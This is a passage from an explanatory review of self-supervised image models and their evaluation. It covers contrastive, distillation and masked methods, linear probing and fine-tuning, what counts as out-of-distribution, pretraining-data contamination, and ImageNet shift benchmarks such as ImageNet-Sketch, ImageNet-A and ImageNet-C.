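# Out-of-distribution generalisation of self-supervised image models: benchmarks, transfer tests and failure modes

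## How image models learn without labels and how their features are tested

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task made from the data themselves, with no human labels or captions. For images, the model might match two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, or fill in hidden parts of a picture. Researchers call this a pretext task because its purpose is to make the network learn about images, and the answer itself isn't needed. They then reuse the network for tasks such as sorting tissue slides, naming birds or finding cars in street scenes, where the images may look little like those used in the original training. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on images unlike the training images. Measuring it for self-supervised models takes some care because labels are used only in a separate final step, which can be done in several ways.

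A modern image classifier has a large backbone and a small head. The backbone turns the pixels into a vector, a list of numbers called the image's features. The head, a classifier or detector on top of the backbone, turns the features into an answer. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network used in much of the older work, produces 2,048 numbers per image and has about 23.5 million weights. A linear head for 1,000 classes adds about two million more. The vision transformer (ViT), now the more common design, cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and produces one vector per patch plus one for the whole image. The whole-image vector is called the class token, although no class label goes into it.

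Cost is the most obvious reason to pretrain the backbone without labels, but labels can also leave out much of an image's content. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that a class label often reduces a rich picture to one concept from a fixed list. A photograph of a beagle asleep on a red sofa is labelled "beagle", and training doesn't reward the network for keeping information about the sofa. Captions keep more, but Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that they still only approximate an image's content and may omit pixel-level detail. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *DINOv3* that some domains, including histopathology, remote sensing and astronomy, have plenty of images but little text to go with them.

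### Matching two versions of one image

The simplest family of methods starts from augmentation: random changes to a training image, such as cropping, colour distortion and blur. Two augmented versions ("views") of one photograph should get similar features, and views of different photographs should not. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, turns this into a loss as follows. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two views of each, so $2N$ views in all. The backbone turns each view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into a shorter vector $z$. For a view $i$ whose partner from the same photograph is view $j$, the loss is

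$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the researcher sets; a small one magnifies differences in similarity. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 0 when $k = i$ and 1 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of view $i$ with itself. The denominator therefore covers the partner and $2(N-1)$ views of other photographs, called "negatives". The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among these candidates would pick the partner. The training program averages the loss over every view in the batch.

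Suppose the batch holds two views each of three photographs, which show a dog, a cat and a lorry. For one view of the dog, the partner is the other dog view, and the four negatives are the two cat views and the two lorry views. Let $\tau$ be 0.5, the similarity to the partner 0.8, and the similarities to the negatives 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2. The numerator is $e^{1.6}$, about 4.95, the denominator is about 9.67, the probability is 0.51 and the loss is 0.67. If the similarity to the partner were only 0.3, the loss would be 1.28. If the network gave every picture the same vector, all five candidates would have the same similarity, and the loss would be $\ln 5$, or 1.61. Researchers call this last outcome collapse, and the negatives discourage it by giving it a high loss.

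If the third photograph had shown another dog, the loss would have pushed the two dogs apart just as hard, because the program has no information about classes. *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) lists this sampling bias among the drawbacks of contrastive methods. These methods also need many negatives. SimCLR gets them from large batches (4,096 images would give each view 8,190 negatives). MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*) uses the same kind of loss but keeps a queue of 65,536 vectors from earlier batches, so the batch itself can be small. The vectors in the queue must be comparable with one another, so they come from a second encoder that changes slowly. At each step, its weights keep 99.9% of their old value and take the rest from the trained encoder. When the second encoder simply copied the first, training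 did not converge.

BYOL drops the negatives. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) train a network, with a small predictor attached, to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for the other view of the same image. Collapse would satisfy this objective perfectly, but it did not happen in their experiments. They suggest that the predictor and the slow copy together make collapse unstable, a hypothesis with some supporting tests. The idea for BYOL came from an experiment in which they trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. A linear classifier reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class photograph collection, using the random network's features, and 18.8% using the trained network's features.

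A model can reach a low pretext loss without learning good features. He and colleagues found this while building MoCo with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each image's activations using the rest of the batch. The layer apparently leaked information about which views belonged together, and the network could use this to lower the loss. They fixed the problem by shuffling the images between processors.

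### Clusters and a teacher network

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which compares images through clusters instead of directly. SwAV learns a few thousand reference vectors called prototypes, assigns each view of an image to them, and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from another view. It spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes to prevent collapse, in which every image ends up in the same cluster. The paper also introduced multi-crop, which adds several small, low-resolution crops to the usual two large ones and so gives more views for little extra computation.

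DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues, uses the same crops but not the even spread. It is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output. Both networks have the same architecture, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. The student must therefore produce the same output for a crop showing little more than a dog's ear as the teacher does for a crop showing most of the dog. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Subtracting a running mean stops any one output from dominating, but alone it would push everything towards a uniform answer. A low temperature has the opposite effect, and the two balance.

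DINOv2 adds a second loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches that are masked in the student's input. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the combined objective as alignment of whole views plus refinement of masked patches. DINOv3 keeps both losses and scales the backbone from 1.1 billion weights to 6.7 billion. In long training runs at this scale, classification accuracy kept rising while the patch features got worse, and segmentation (labelling every pixel) declined after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues addressed this with Gram anchoring, which penalises the student when the pairwise similarities between an image's patches drift from those an earlier version of the model produced. The features themselves can still change as long as these similarities stay the same.

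### Predicting what is hidden

The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, so it needs no pairs of views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into 196 patches, hide 75% of them at random and run the backbone on the remaining 49. A small second network, the decoder, then predicts the missing pixels and is discarded after pretraining. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. The high masking ratio matters because neighbouring patches are so alike that a network could fill in a small gap by extending lines and textures. MAE also works with cropping as its only augmentation, whereas the matching methods depend heavily on the choice of augmentations, which determines what their features leave out.

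A model trained to rebuild hidden pixels has to learn detail that recognition may not need. Joint-embedding prediction also hides part of the image, but the model predicts a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes three components: a context encoder for the visible part, a target encoder for the hidden part, which gradients do not update directly, and a predictor that predicts the target encoder's representation from the context encoder's. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA, which uses one large block of the picture to predict the representations of several other blocks.

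These families are not sharply separated. Wu and colleagues count DINO as a joint-embedding predictive method, while Siméoni and colleagues place it with the methods that discriminate between images. Wu and colleagues' own method, VISReg, matches views without negatives or a teacher. It prevents collapse with an explicit penalty that pushes every output dimension to vary by a set amount across the batch and pushes the outputs towards a normal distribution along random directions.

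### From features to a score

Every evaluation involves three collections of images. Researchers pretrain the backbone on the pretraining set, attach a new head and train it on a labelled head-training set, and then score the result on a test set. (The new head is not the projection head of SimCLR or DINO, which goes in the bin after pretraining.) On the standard ImageNet benchmark the first two collections hold the same photographs, first without their labels and then with them, so a high score there says little about transfer. The common protocols differ mostly in how much of the network learns from the labels, and from how many:

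- k-nearest neighbours stores the features of the labelled images and gives a new image the label that its k closest stored images vote for.
- A linear probe trains a linear classifier on frozen features, which means that the backbone's weights do not change.
- Fine-tuning continues to train the whole backbone, together with the head, on the labels.
- Training on 1% or 10% of the labels, usually by fine-tuning, leaves about 13 or 128 images for each ImageNet class.
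- Few-shot episodes draw many small classification problems at random and average the scores; "5-way 20-shot" means five classes with 20 labelled images of each.
- Detection transfer builds an object detector on the backbone, trains it on images with labelled boxes, and scores how well it finds and names objects, usually by mean average precision (mAP, higher being better).

k-nearest neighbours does no training but still uses labels, since the stored images vote with them. Papers often file the 1% and 10% protocols under "semi-supervised learning". Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, follow that habit but note that the term originally meant using labelled and unlabelled data at the same time.

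The choice of test can change how two models compare. SwAV and DINO both reach 75.3% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a linear probe, but with a nearest-neighbour classifier DINO reaches 67.5% and SwAV 65.7%. In the MAE experiments, cutting the decoder from eight layers to one lowered linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's last layers, which specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers, but a linear probe cannot. A linear probe therefore measures how directly the frozen features separate the classes, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the weights are for further training.

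Test results also depend on the settings used. Caron and colleagues found that DINO's accuracy varied considerably with the learning rate in both linear probing and fine-tuning, and they added the nearest-neighbour test partly because it has almost nothing to tune. The best initial learning rate for MoCo's linear probe was 30, which would be far too high for most networks.

### What the models are up against, and how much data they use

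The oldest comparison is with a supervised model, which has learned from class labels. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compares thirteen self-supervised backbones with one supervised baseline, all ResNet-50 and all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. This is about as clean a comparison as published models allow, although Ericsson and colleagues could not control the length of training or the augmentations. The baseline's score also varies between papers. For a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the SwAV paper reports 76.5%, Ericsson and colleagues 77.2%, and the DINO paper 79.3%. SwAV's 75.3% is therefore between 1.2 and 4 points behind supervision, depending on the baseline.

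The other comparison is with weakly supervised models, which learn from images paired with captions. CLIP is the best known, and SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are later examples. These comparisons are harder to read, because the rival usually differs in its training images as well as its objective, and often in size. The amounts of data have also changed enormously:

| Models | Pretraining data |
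| --- | --- |
| SimCLR, BYOL, SwAV, DINO, MAE | 1.28 million ImageNet photographs |
| MoCo, larger version | 940 million Instagram images |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, most of them selected from 1.2 billion on the web |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million images selected from about 17 billion on Instagram, plus smaller sets |
| SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder | more than 40 billion image and caption pairs |

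More images do not help much by themselves. Going from ImageNet to the Instagram set gave MoCo over 700 times as many images and raised its detection score on the PASCAL VOC benchmark from 55.9 to 57.2. This is one reason the later projects put so much work into selecting images, which reintroduces human judgement. Oquab and colleagues built most of DINOv2's set by searching the web pool for images similar to those in existing curated datasets, including ImageNet. One training batch in ten for DINOv3 comes from ImageNet alone. Neither model's loss uses labels, but people had chosen ImageNet's photographs class by class.

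## What counts as out of distribution for a model trained without labels

A classifier trained from scratch has one training set, so "out of distribution" simply means unlike the images in that set. A self-supervised backbone with a head on top has learned from two sets, and a test image can resemble one of them and not the other. The phrase has a definite meaning only when the writer adds relative to which set. All four combinations occur in practice:

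| Pretraining set | Head-training set | Test image | Relative to pretraining | Relative to head-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs | another ImageNet photograph | familiar | familiar |
| 1.7 billion web images | ImageNet photographs | a sketch of a dog | probably familiar | new |
| ImageNet photographs | X-rays from one hospital | another X-ray from that hospital | new | familiar |
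| ImageNet photographs | X-rays from one hospital | an X-ray from a different hospital | new | new |

Papers on robustness usually define "in distribution" (ID) relative to the data used to train the head. ID accuracy is accuracy on new images from that distribution, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images from a shifted one, and the accuracy drop is the first minus the second. None of these numbers isolates a mismatch between pretraining and everything after it. If a backbone pretrained on photographs produces poor features for X-rays, a head trained on X-rays from one hospital will have low ID accuracy there, but its accuracy may not drop at another hospital. *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) tested this mismatch by pretraining on one variant of a dataset and fine-tuning on another with 250 to 4,000 labelled images. Performance fell most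 consistently when the viewpoint varied in the fine-tuning images but had not varied in pretraining.

### New styles, classes, domains and tasks

"OOD generalisation" also covers four different kinds of novelty. One is a new style, which keeps the classes but changes how they look, so a head that learned "beagle" from photographs must name a drawing of a beagle. With one linear probe trained on ImageNet, the largest DINOv2 model of Oquab and colleagues reaches 86.5% accuracy on new ImageNet photographs and 62.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches of the same classes.

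New classes are harder to define without labels. For a supervised model, a new class is one missing from its training labels. A self-supervised model has no labels, so a new class can only be a kind of object missing from the pretraining images, and researchers have to remove it deliberately. Oquab and colleagues did this with ImageNet-22k, a collection of 14 million images that includes the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Pretraining without those classes lowered linear-probe accuracy on them only from 85.9% to 85.3%. Accuracy fell further, from 73.5% to 70.3%, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 models. This is a fairly mild test, since the remaining classes include close relatives of the missing ones, such as many other dogs. The ImageNet-CoG benchmark grades new classes by their distance from the old ones.

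In a new domain, the images look nothing like ordinary photographs (they may be X-rays or satellite pictures), and the head is trained on labels from that domain. Scores vary widely between datasets. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes on a DINOv3 model with about 300 million weights. They scored 97.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, and 5.1% on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. The paper uses a dataset's average probing error to measure how difficult transfer to it is, but that error depends on both how unfamiliar the images are and how hard the classification task is. EuroSAT has ten kinds of land use to tell apart, while RxRx1 has over a thousand genetic treatments, which would probably be hard to distinguish with any features.

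The task can change while the images stay the same. Object detection on everyday photographs, for example, requires a set of names and boxes instead of a single name. Strictly speaking, every downstream task is new to a self-supervised backbone, though some are further from the pretext task than others. The domain and the task can also both be new, as in detecting polyps in endoscopy images, and a low mAP there is not enough to tell whether the domain, the task or both are the cause.

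### Flagging unfamiliar images

All of these cases have a right answer, and the test is whether the model gives it. OOD detection is a separate problem, in which the system should reject images that do not belong instead of classifying them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses a formal version in which the classifier has a fixed list of classes and the OOD images come from classes outside it. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for an image $x$, accepts the image if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ for a chosen threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of a lorry, no class on its list is right, so the detector should reject the image. If it receives a sketch of a cat, the right answer is "cat", so rejecting the sketch is a mistake.

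Good generalisation and good detection do not always go together. Krumpl and colleagues took 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways, some with contrastive pretraining, and ran 21 detection methods on each with eight sets of unfamiliar images. They measured the probability that a familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. Detection improved with ID accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original training recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is so weak that the safer reading is that further gains in accuracy did not improve detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite a sharper conflict from work by Harun and colleagues, in which training that clustered each class's features more tightly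 around a single point improved detection but worsened OOD generalisation.

How far out of distribution a dataset is also depends on the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the classifier's training images. Photographs of house numbers are mid for a classifier trained on CIFAR, a set of tiny photographs of objects and animals, but far for one trained on TinyImageNet.

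### In-support and out-of-support shifts

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) call a shift in-support if every image from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the original one, and out-of-support if some could not.

Their in-support example is a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The shifted set reverses these proportions, so indoor dogs and outdoor cats, which were rare in the training data, become common. A classifier that used only the background would score 90% before the shift and 10% after it. Their out-of-support example is a classifier trained on photographs taken by day and tested on photographs taken at night, where the lighting is unlike any in the training data.

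The original distribution here is the one that supplies the labelled images. Night photographs can be outside the support of the head-training set but well within that of the pretraining set, which is the main reason to hope that pretraining helps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helped with out-of-support shifts but hardly at all with in-support ones.

The definition needs the word "reasonably" because no finite training set contains the exact test image. To apply the definition, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original images from the shifted ones and used it to estimate how likely each shifted image was under the original distribution. This method placed some ImageNet-Sketch images in the in-support group, since a few of the sketches look nearly photographic.

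### A sketch of a dog

A sketch of a dog is new to a head trained on photographs, but probably not to a backbone pretrained on web images, because the web is full of drawings. The best measurements come from CLIP, which researchers can retrain on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image and caption pairs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's own training set.

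For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every image in the web set that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million deduplicated images. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. Judging by the trend for models trained on ImageNet alone, a model as good as the retrained CLIP on photographs would have scored roughly 14%, so the retrained CLIP seems to generalise strongly to sketches.

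However, deleting the sketches that resemble the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish sample contamination (copies of test images in the training data) from domain contamination (other images in the same style). They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions (drawings, paintings, graphics) and ran it on a pruned set from the 2023 study. At least 6.4% of that set, around 11 million images, were renditions.

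Next they trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had marked as photographs. It scored 17.8% on test sets of renditions with stray photographs removed. When they replaced 13 million of the training photographs with renditions, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 39.7% to 39.0%. Since 17.8% is far above chance, some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to renditions. But more than half of the higher score depended on having renditions in the training data.

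These results are for CLIP, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect them to hold for other training objectives, citing earlier work in which SimCLR and CLIP were similarly robust when trained on the same data. DINOv3's 1.7 billion Instagram images may well include a smaller share of drawings than LAION. Even if the share of renditions were a hundredth of the lowest estimate for LAION (7.9%), the set would still contain about 1.3 million of them. Because the backbone could have learned the features of sketches from these images, ImageNet-Sketch can test whether a head trained on photographs still works on sketches, but not whether the backbone extrapolates to a style absent from its training data.

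The same ambiguity affects comparisons between self-supervised models. Oquab and colleagues report 59.3% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a DINOv2 model and 38.5% for a similarly sized model pretrained on ImageNet-22k with iBOT, an earlier method. The 21-point gap may come partly from the method and partly from drawings in the pretraining data, and the scores alone don't separate the two effects.

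The boundaries of a domain are also unclear. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the sketch domain should include tattoos, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. A year later they chose texture as the criterion, so an image with flat or simplified textures counts as a rendition. A harder case is a backbone trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, but no sketches of dogs. A dog sketch is then out of support, although the backbone has seen both dogs and sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can combine the two.

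### Pretraining sets built to resemble the benchmarks

Oquab and colleagues deliberately chose pretraining images for DINOv2 that resemble its test images. Flowers-102, a benchmark of flower species, has 1,020 training photographs. They sorted their web pool into 100,000 clusters, picked every cluster that matched more than three of the flower photographs, and drew 10,000 images from each. They cut the resulting 1.06 million images to a million, or about 980 per flower photograph. They added another million in the same way using the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which has 3,680 photographs.

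Oquab and colleagues used Flowers and Pets as search queries when they built DINOv2's pretraining set, and did not add the photographs from either dataset directly. They did add all of ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and a collection of Mapillary street photographs. DINOv2's list of sources therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Odonnat and colleagues cite it for, that pretraining sets typically include Flowers and Pets.

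Even if only the weaker claim is true, a Flowers test photograph resembles images DINOv2 was trained on. The 99.6% accuracy that Odonnat and colleagues got with a linear probe is therefore good evidence that the features separate flower species, but almost no evidence of how well they would work on a subject for which nobody had searched the web for training images.

Oquab and colleagues kept a few datasets out of the search for this reason, including iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Places205 (scenes). Pretraining on their set instead of ImageNet-22k raised accuracy from 81.1% to 82.3% on iNaturalist 2018 and from 67.0% to 67.6% on Places205. They conclude that scale and diversity can benefit unseen domains. The gains are small, though, and the domains were only partly unseen, because the search queries included birds, flowers, pets and scenes.

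An experiment by Siméoni and colleagues suggests that retrieving training images helps on some benchmarks much more than on others. Compared with raw web images, a set retrieved with DINOv2's method raised accuracy on iNaturalist 2021 from 70.1% to 86.0%, but on ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd positions and from odd angles, only from 70.3% to 70.7%. A set balanced across clusters, chosen without reference to any benchmark, reached 72.3% on ObjectNet but only 81.3% on iNaturalist.

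### What overlap spoils, and what removing duplicates fixes

Overlap between the head-training set and the test set inflates test accuracy most directly, because the copied image comes with its label. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the labelled training set. A network that has memorised the training image gets the test image right without having to generalise. A copy in an unlabelled pretraining set may give the backbone unusually good features for that image, but it can't supply the label.

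Copies of test images in pretraining data have little measured effect on accuracy, even in models trained with labels or captions. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in JFT-300M, a private Google collection. Deleting them from the validation set left the two reported accuracies unchanged at 76.4% and 77.5%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a similar result. In the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the median overlap across test sets was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

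The CLIP analysis compares accuracy on test images with and without copies in the pretraining data. This comparison is a little unreliable because the copied images are not a random sample. On one video dataset, accuracy was 20% lower on the copied images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for this sampling problem, and concludes from its own analysis that similar images in the pretraining data do improve accuracy on naturally shifted test sets.

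Removing near-duplicates therefore deals with copies, which seem to matter little, but leaves images with shared style and subject matter, which can matter a lot. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues discarded roughly 350 million of 1.1 billion web images for being too close to the training or test images of their benchmarks, then collected up to a million lookalikes for each of many of those benchmarks from the remaining images. The number of near-duplicates found also depends on the image encoder used to compare images. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, checked one set of medical images against a public pretraining collection and found extremely close matches for 19.8% of them with one encoder and 4.2% with another.

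How much overlap between pretraining and test data matters depends on the claim. *MMATR-X* (2026), a study of satellite and radar images, argues that a shared sensor type or region is not contamination in itself, and that the main concern is whether the test images were exposed during pretraining. Its audit found 160 exposed images in one radar benchmark, and removing them lowered mAP by 0.1. That standard is reasonable for the claim that the features work on radar images of this kind, which may be all a user with such images needs to know. Shared style or subject also does little harm when comparing two backbones pretrained on the same set. But it undermines the claim that a model can handle kinds of image it never trained on, and it makes a method pretrained on ImageNet harder to compare with one pretrained on the web.

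Having similar images in the pretraining set does not guarantee success either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP, without any labelled examples, correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close match in LAION and 69% of those with a duplicate. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found a much weaker link between similarity and accuracy after fine-tuning CLIP-based models on some domains and testing them on others. A better predictor of accuracy was how closely the pretrained model had already matched the image to its class name. Accuracy after fine-tuning could be almost zero when that match was poor, but was close to perfect when it was good. Their measure needs a text encoder, so it has no direct equivalent for a model trained on images alone, and they leave that extension to future work.

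## Test sets for distribution shift and the scores computed from them

Most robustness studies train a head on ImageNet photographs and test it on a few other image sets that use ImageNet's class names. They usually measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 labelled photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The other test sets depart from it in very different ways.

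| Test set | Size | ImageNet classes | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReaL | almost all of the 50,000 | 1,000 | the validation photographs with new labels |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs from the same source |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
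| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 | the validation photographs with noise, blur and so on |

### Building the ImageNet variants

ReaL keeps ImageNet's images and changes only the labels, so it isn't a distribution shift. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when it shows both a desk and a monitor. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new human judgements with the help of predictions from a varied set of image models. In ReaL, a photograph can have several labels, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. Beyer and colleagues found that some of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from models fitting quirks of the original labelling.

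In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process to build ImageNet-V2, a test set they intended to have no distribution shift. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years and asked at least ten crowd workers per photograph whether it showed the intended class. The models they tested were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test data, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

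The size of the loss depended on how Recht and colleagues selected the photographs. Each photograph has a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for its class. When they chose ten photographs per class to match the selection frequencies in the validation set, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. People usually call this version V2. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points when they chose ten photographs per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points when they chose the ten most frequently selected. The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand, so wrong labels can't explain the differences. Engstrom and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that a few votes give such a noisy estimate of selection frequency that the matching favoured harder photographs. They could not account for about 3.6 points of the fall.

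ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the images. Sketches lack most colour and texture, so a head that recognises dogs by their fur should do badly on them. ImageNet also contains some images of this kind, even though the original instructions told crowd workers to avoid drawings and paintings. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the validation set and found 410 single-label images in which the object was a toy, a drawing or some other imitation.

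Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, running a ResNet-50 on them and keeping only the ones it misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on this set against ImageNet accuracy and found a bend at the level of a ResNet-50, about 76%. Models below the bend score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A low score may therefore only mean that a model is about as good as the ResNet-50 used for filtering. This affects many of the older self-supervised backbones, which are also ResNet-50s.

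For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects with a mobile app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. Accuracy falls by about 40–45% from ImageNet. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objects that the test runs object classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object itself, but Taori and colleagues point out that a substantial drop remained after Borji's corrections. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the licence forbids using the images to tune any model's parameters, so researchers can't train a probe on ObjectNet and can only test heads trained on other data.

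ImageNet-C starts from the validation photographs and adds computer-generated damage such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019 with 15 types of corruption at five severities, and they score it by error, so lower is better. For a model $f$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the mean corruption error is

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

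The corruption score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a 2012 network. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every corruption scores 50. If AlexNet were wrong on 80% of the images, this model would be wrong on 40%. Blur is one of the corruptions and also a common augmentation in self-supervised training, so a backbone may have learned to ignore it before the test.

All of these sets contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. For the variants, they took images on which two strong models (GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model) agreed, counted how often the label disagreed with both, and subtracted the rate at which the same two models are jointly wrong on the re-annotated ImageNet images. They estimate that around 1.5% of ImageNet-R, 4% of V2, and 6% of both Sketch and ImageNet-A are mislabelled. They call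 these estimates lower bounds, but that holds only if the two models share mistakes no more often on sketches and awkward photographs than on ordinary ones, which seems doubtful. Label errors can also change comparisons between models. With the corrected validation labels, a DINOv3 classifier gained 1.2 points and the largest SigLIP 2 model gained 2.25, so the gap between them grew from 0.25 points to 1.3.

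### Hospitals, regions, cameras and drawing styles

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use three of them:

- Camelyon17 has patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the classifier must decide whether a patch contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that is absent from the head-training set, so the main changes are in staining and imaging.
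- FMoW has satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.
- iWildCam has photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras. The OOD images come from cameras in new places, which differ in angle, lighting and background.

As with the X-rays in the last section, the drop in accuracy between Camelyon17's hospitals doesn't measure whether a backbone's features suit tissue slides.

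DomainNet, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Researchers train the head on one or more styles and test it on another. Most images came from searching the web for the class name together with the style name, and people then filtered the results. The style labels of these images therefore largely reflect the search terms used to find them.

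### Accuracy drop, worst group and effective robustness

The accuracy drop (ID minus OOD accuracy) is meaningful only if both accuracies are measured on the same classes. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes, so Taori and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy on the same 200. Treating the drop as a failure of the model also assumes that a perfect classifier would show no drop. This is plausible for ImageNet-V2, since people classify its images about as accurately as the original photographs.

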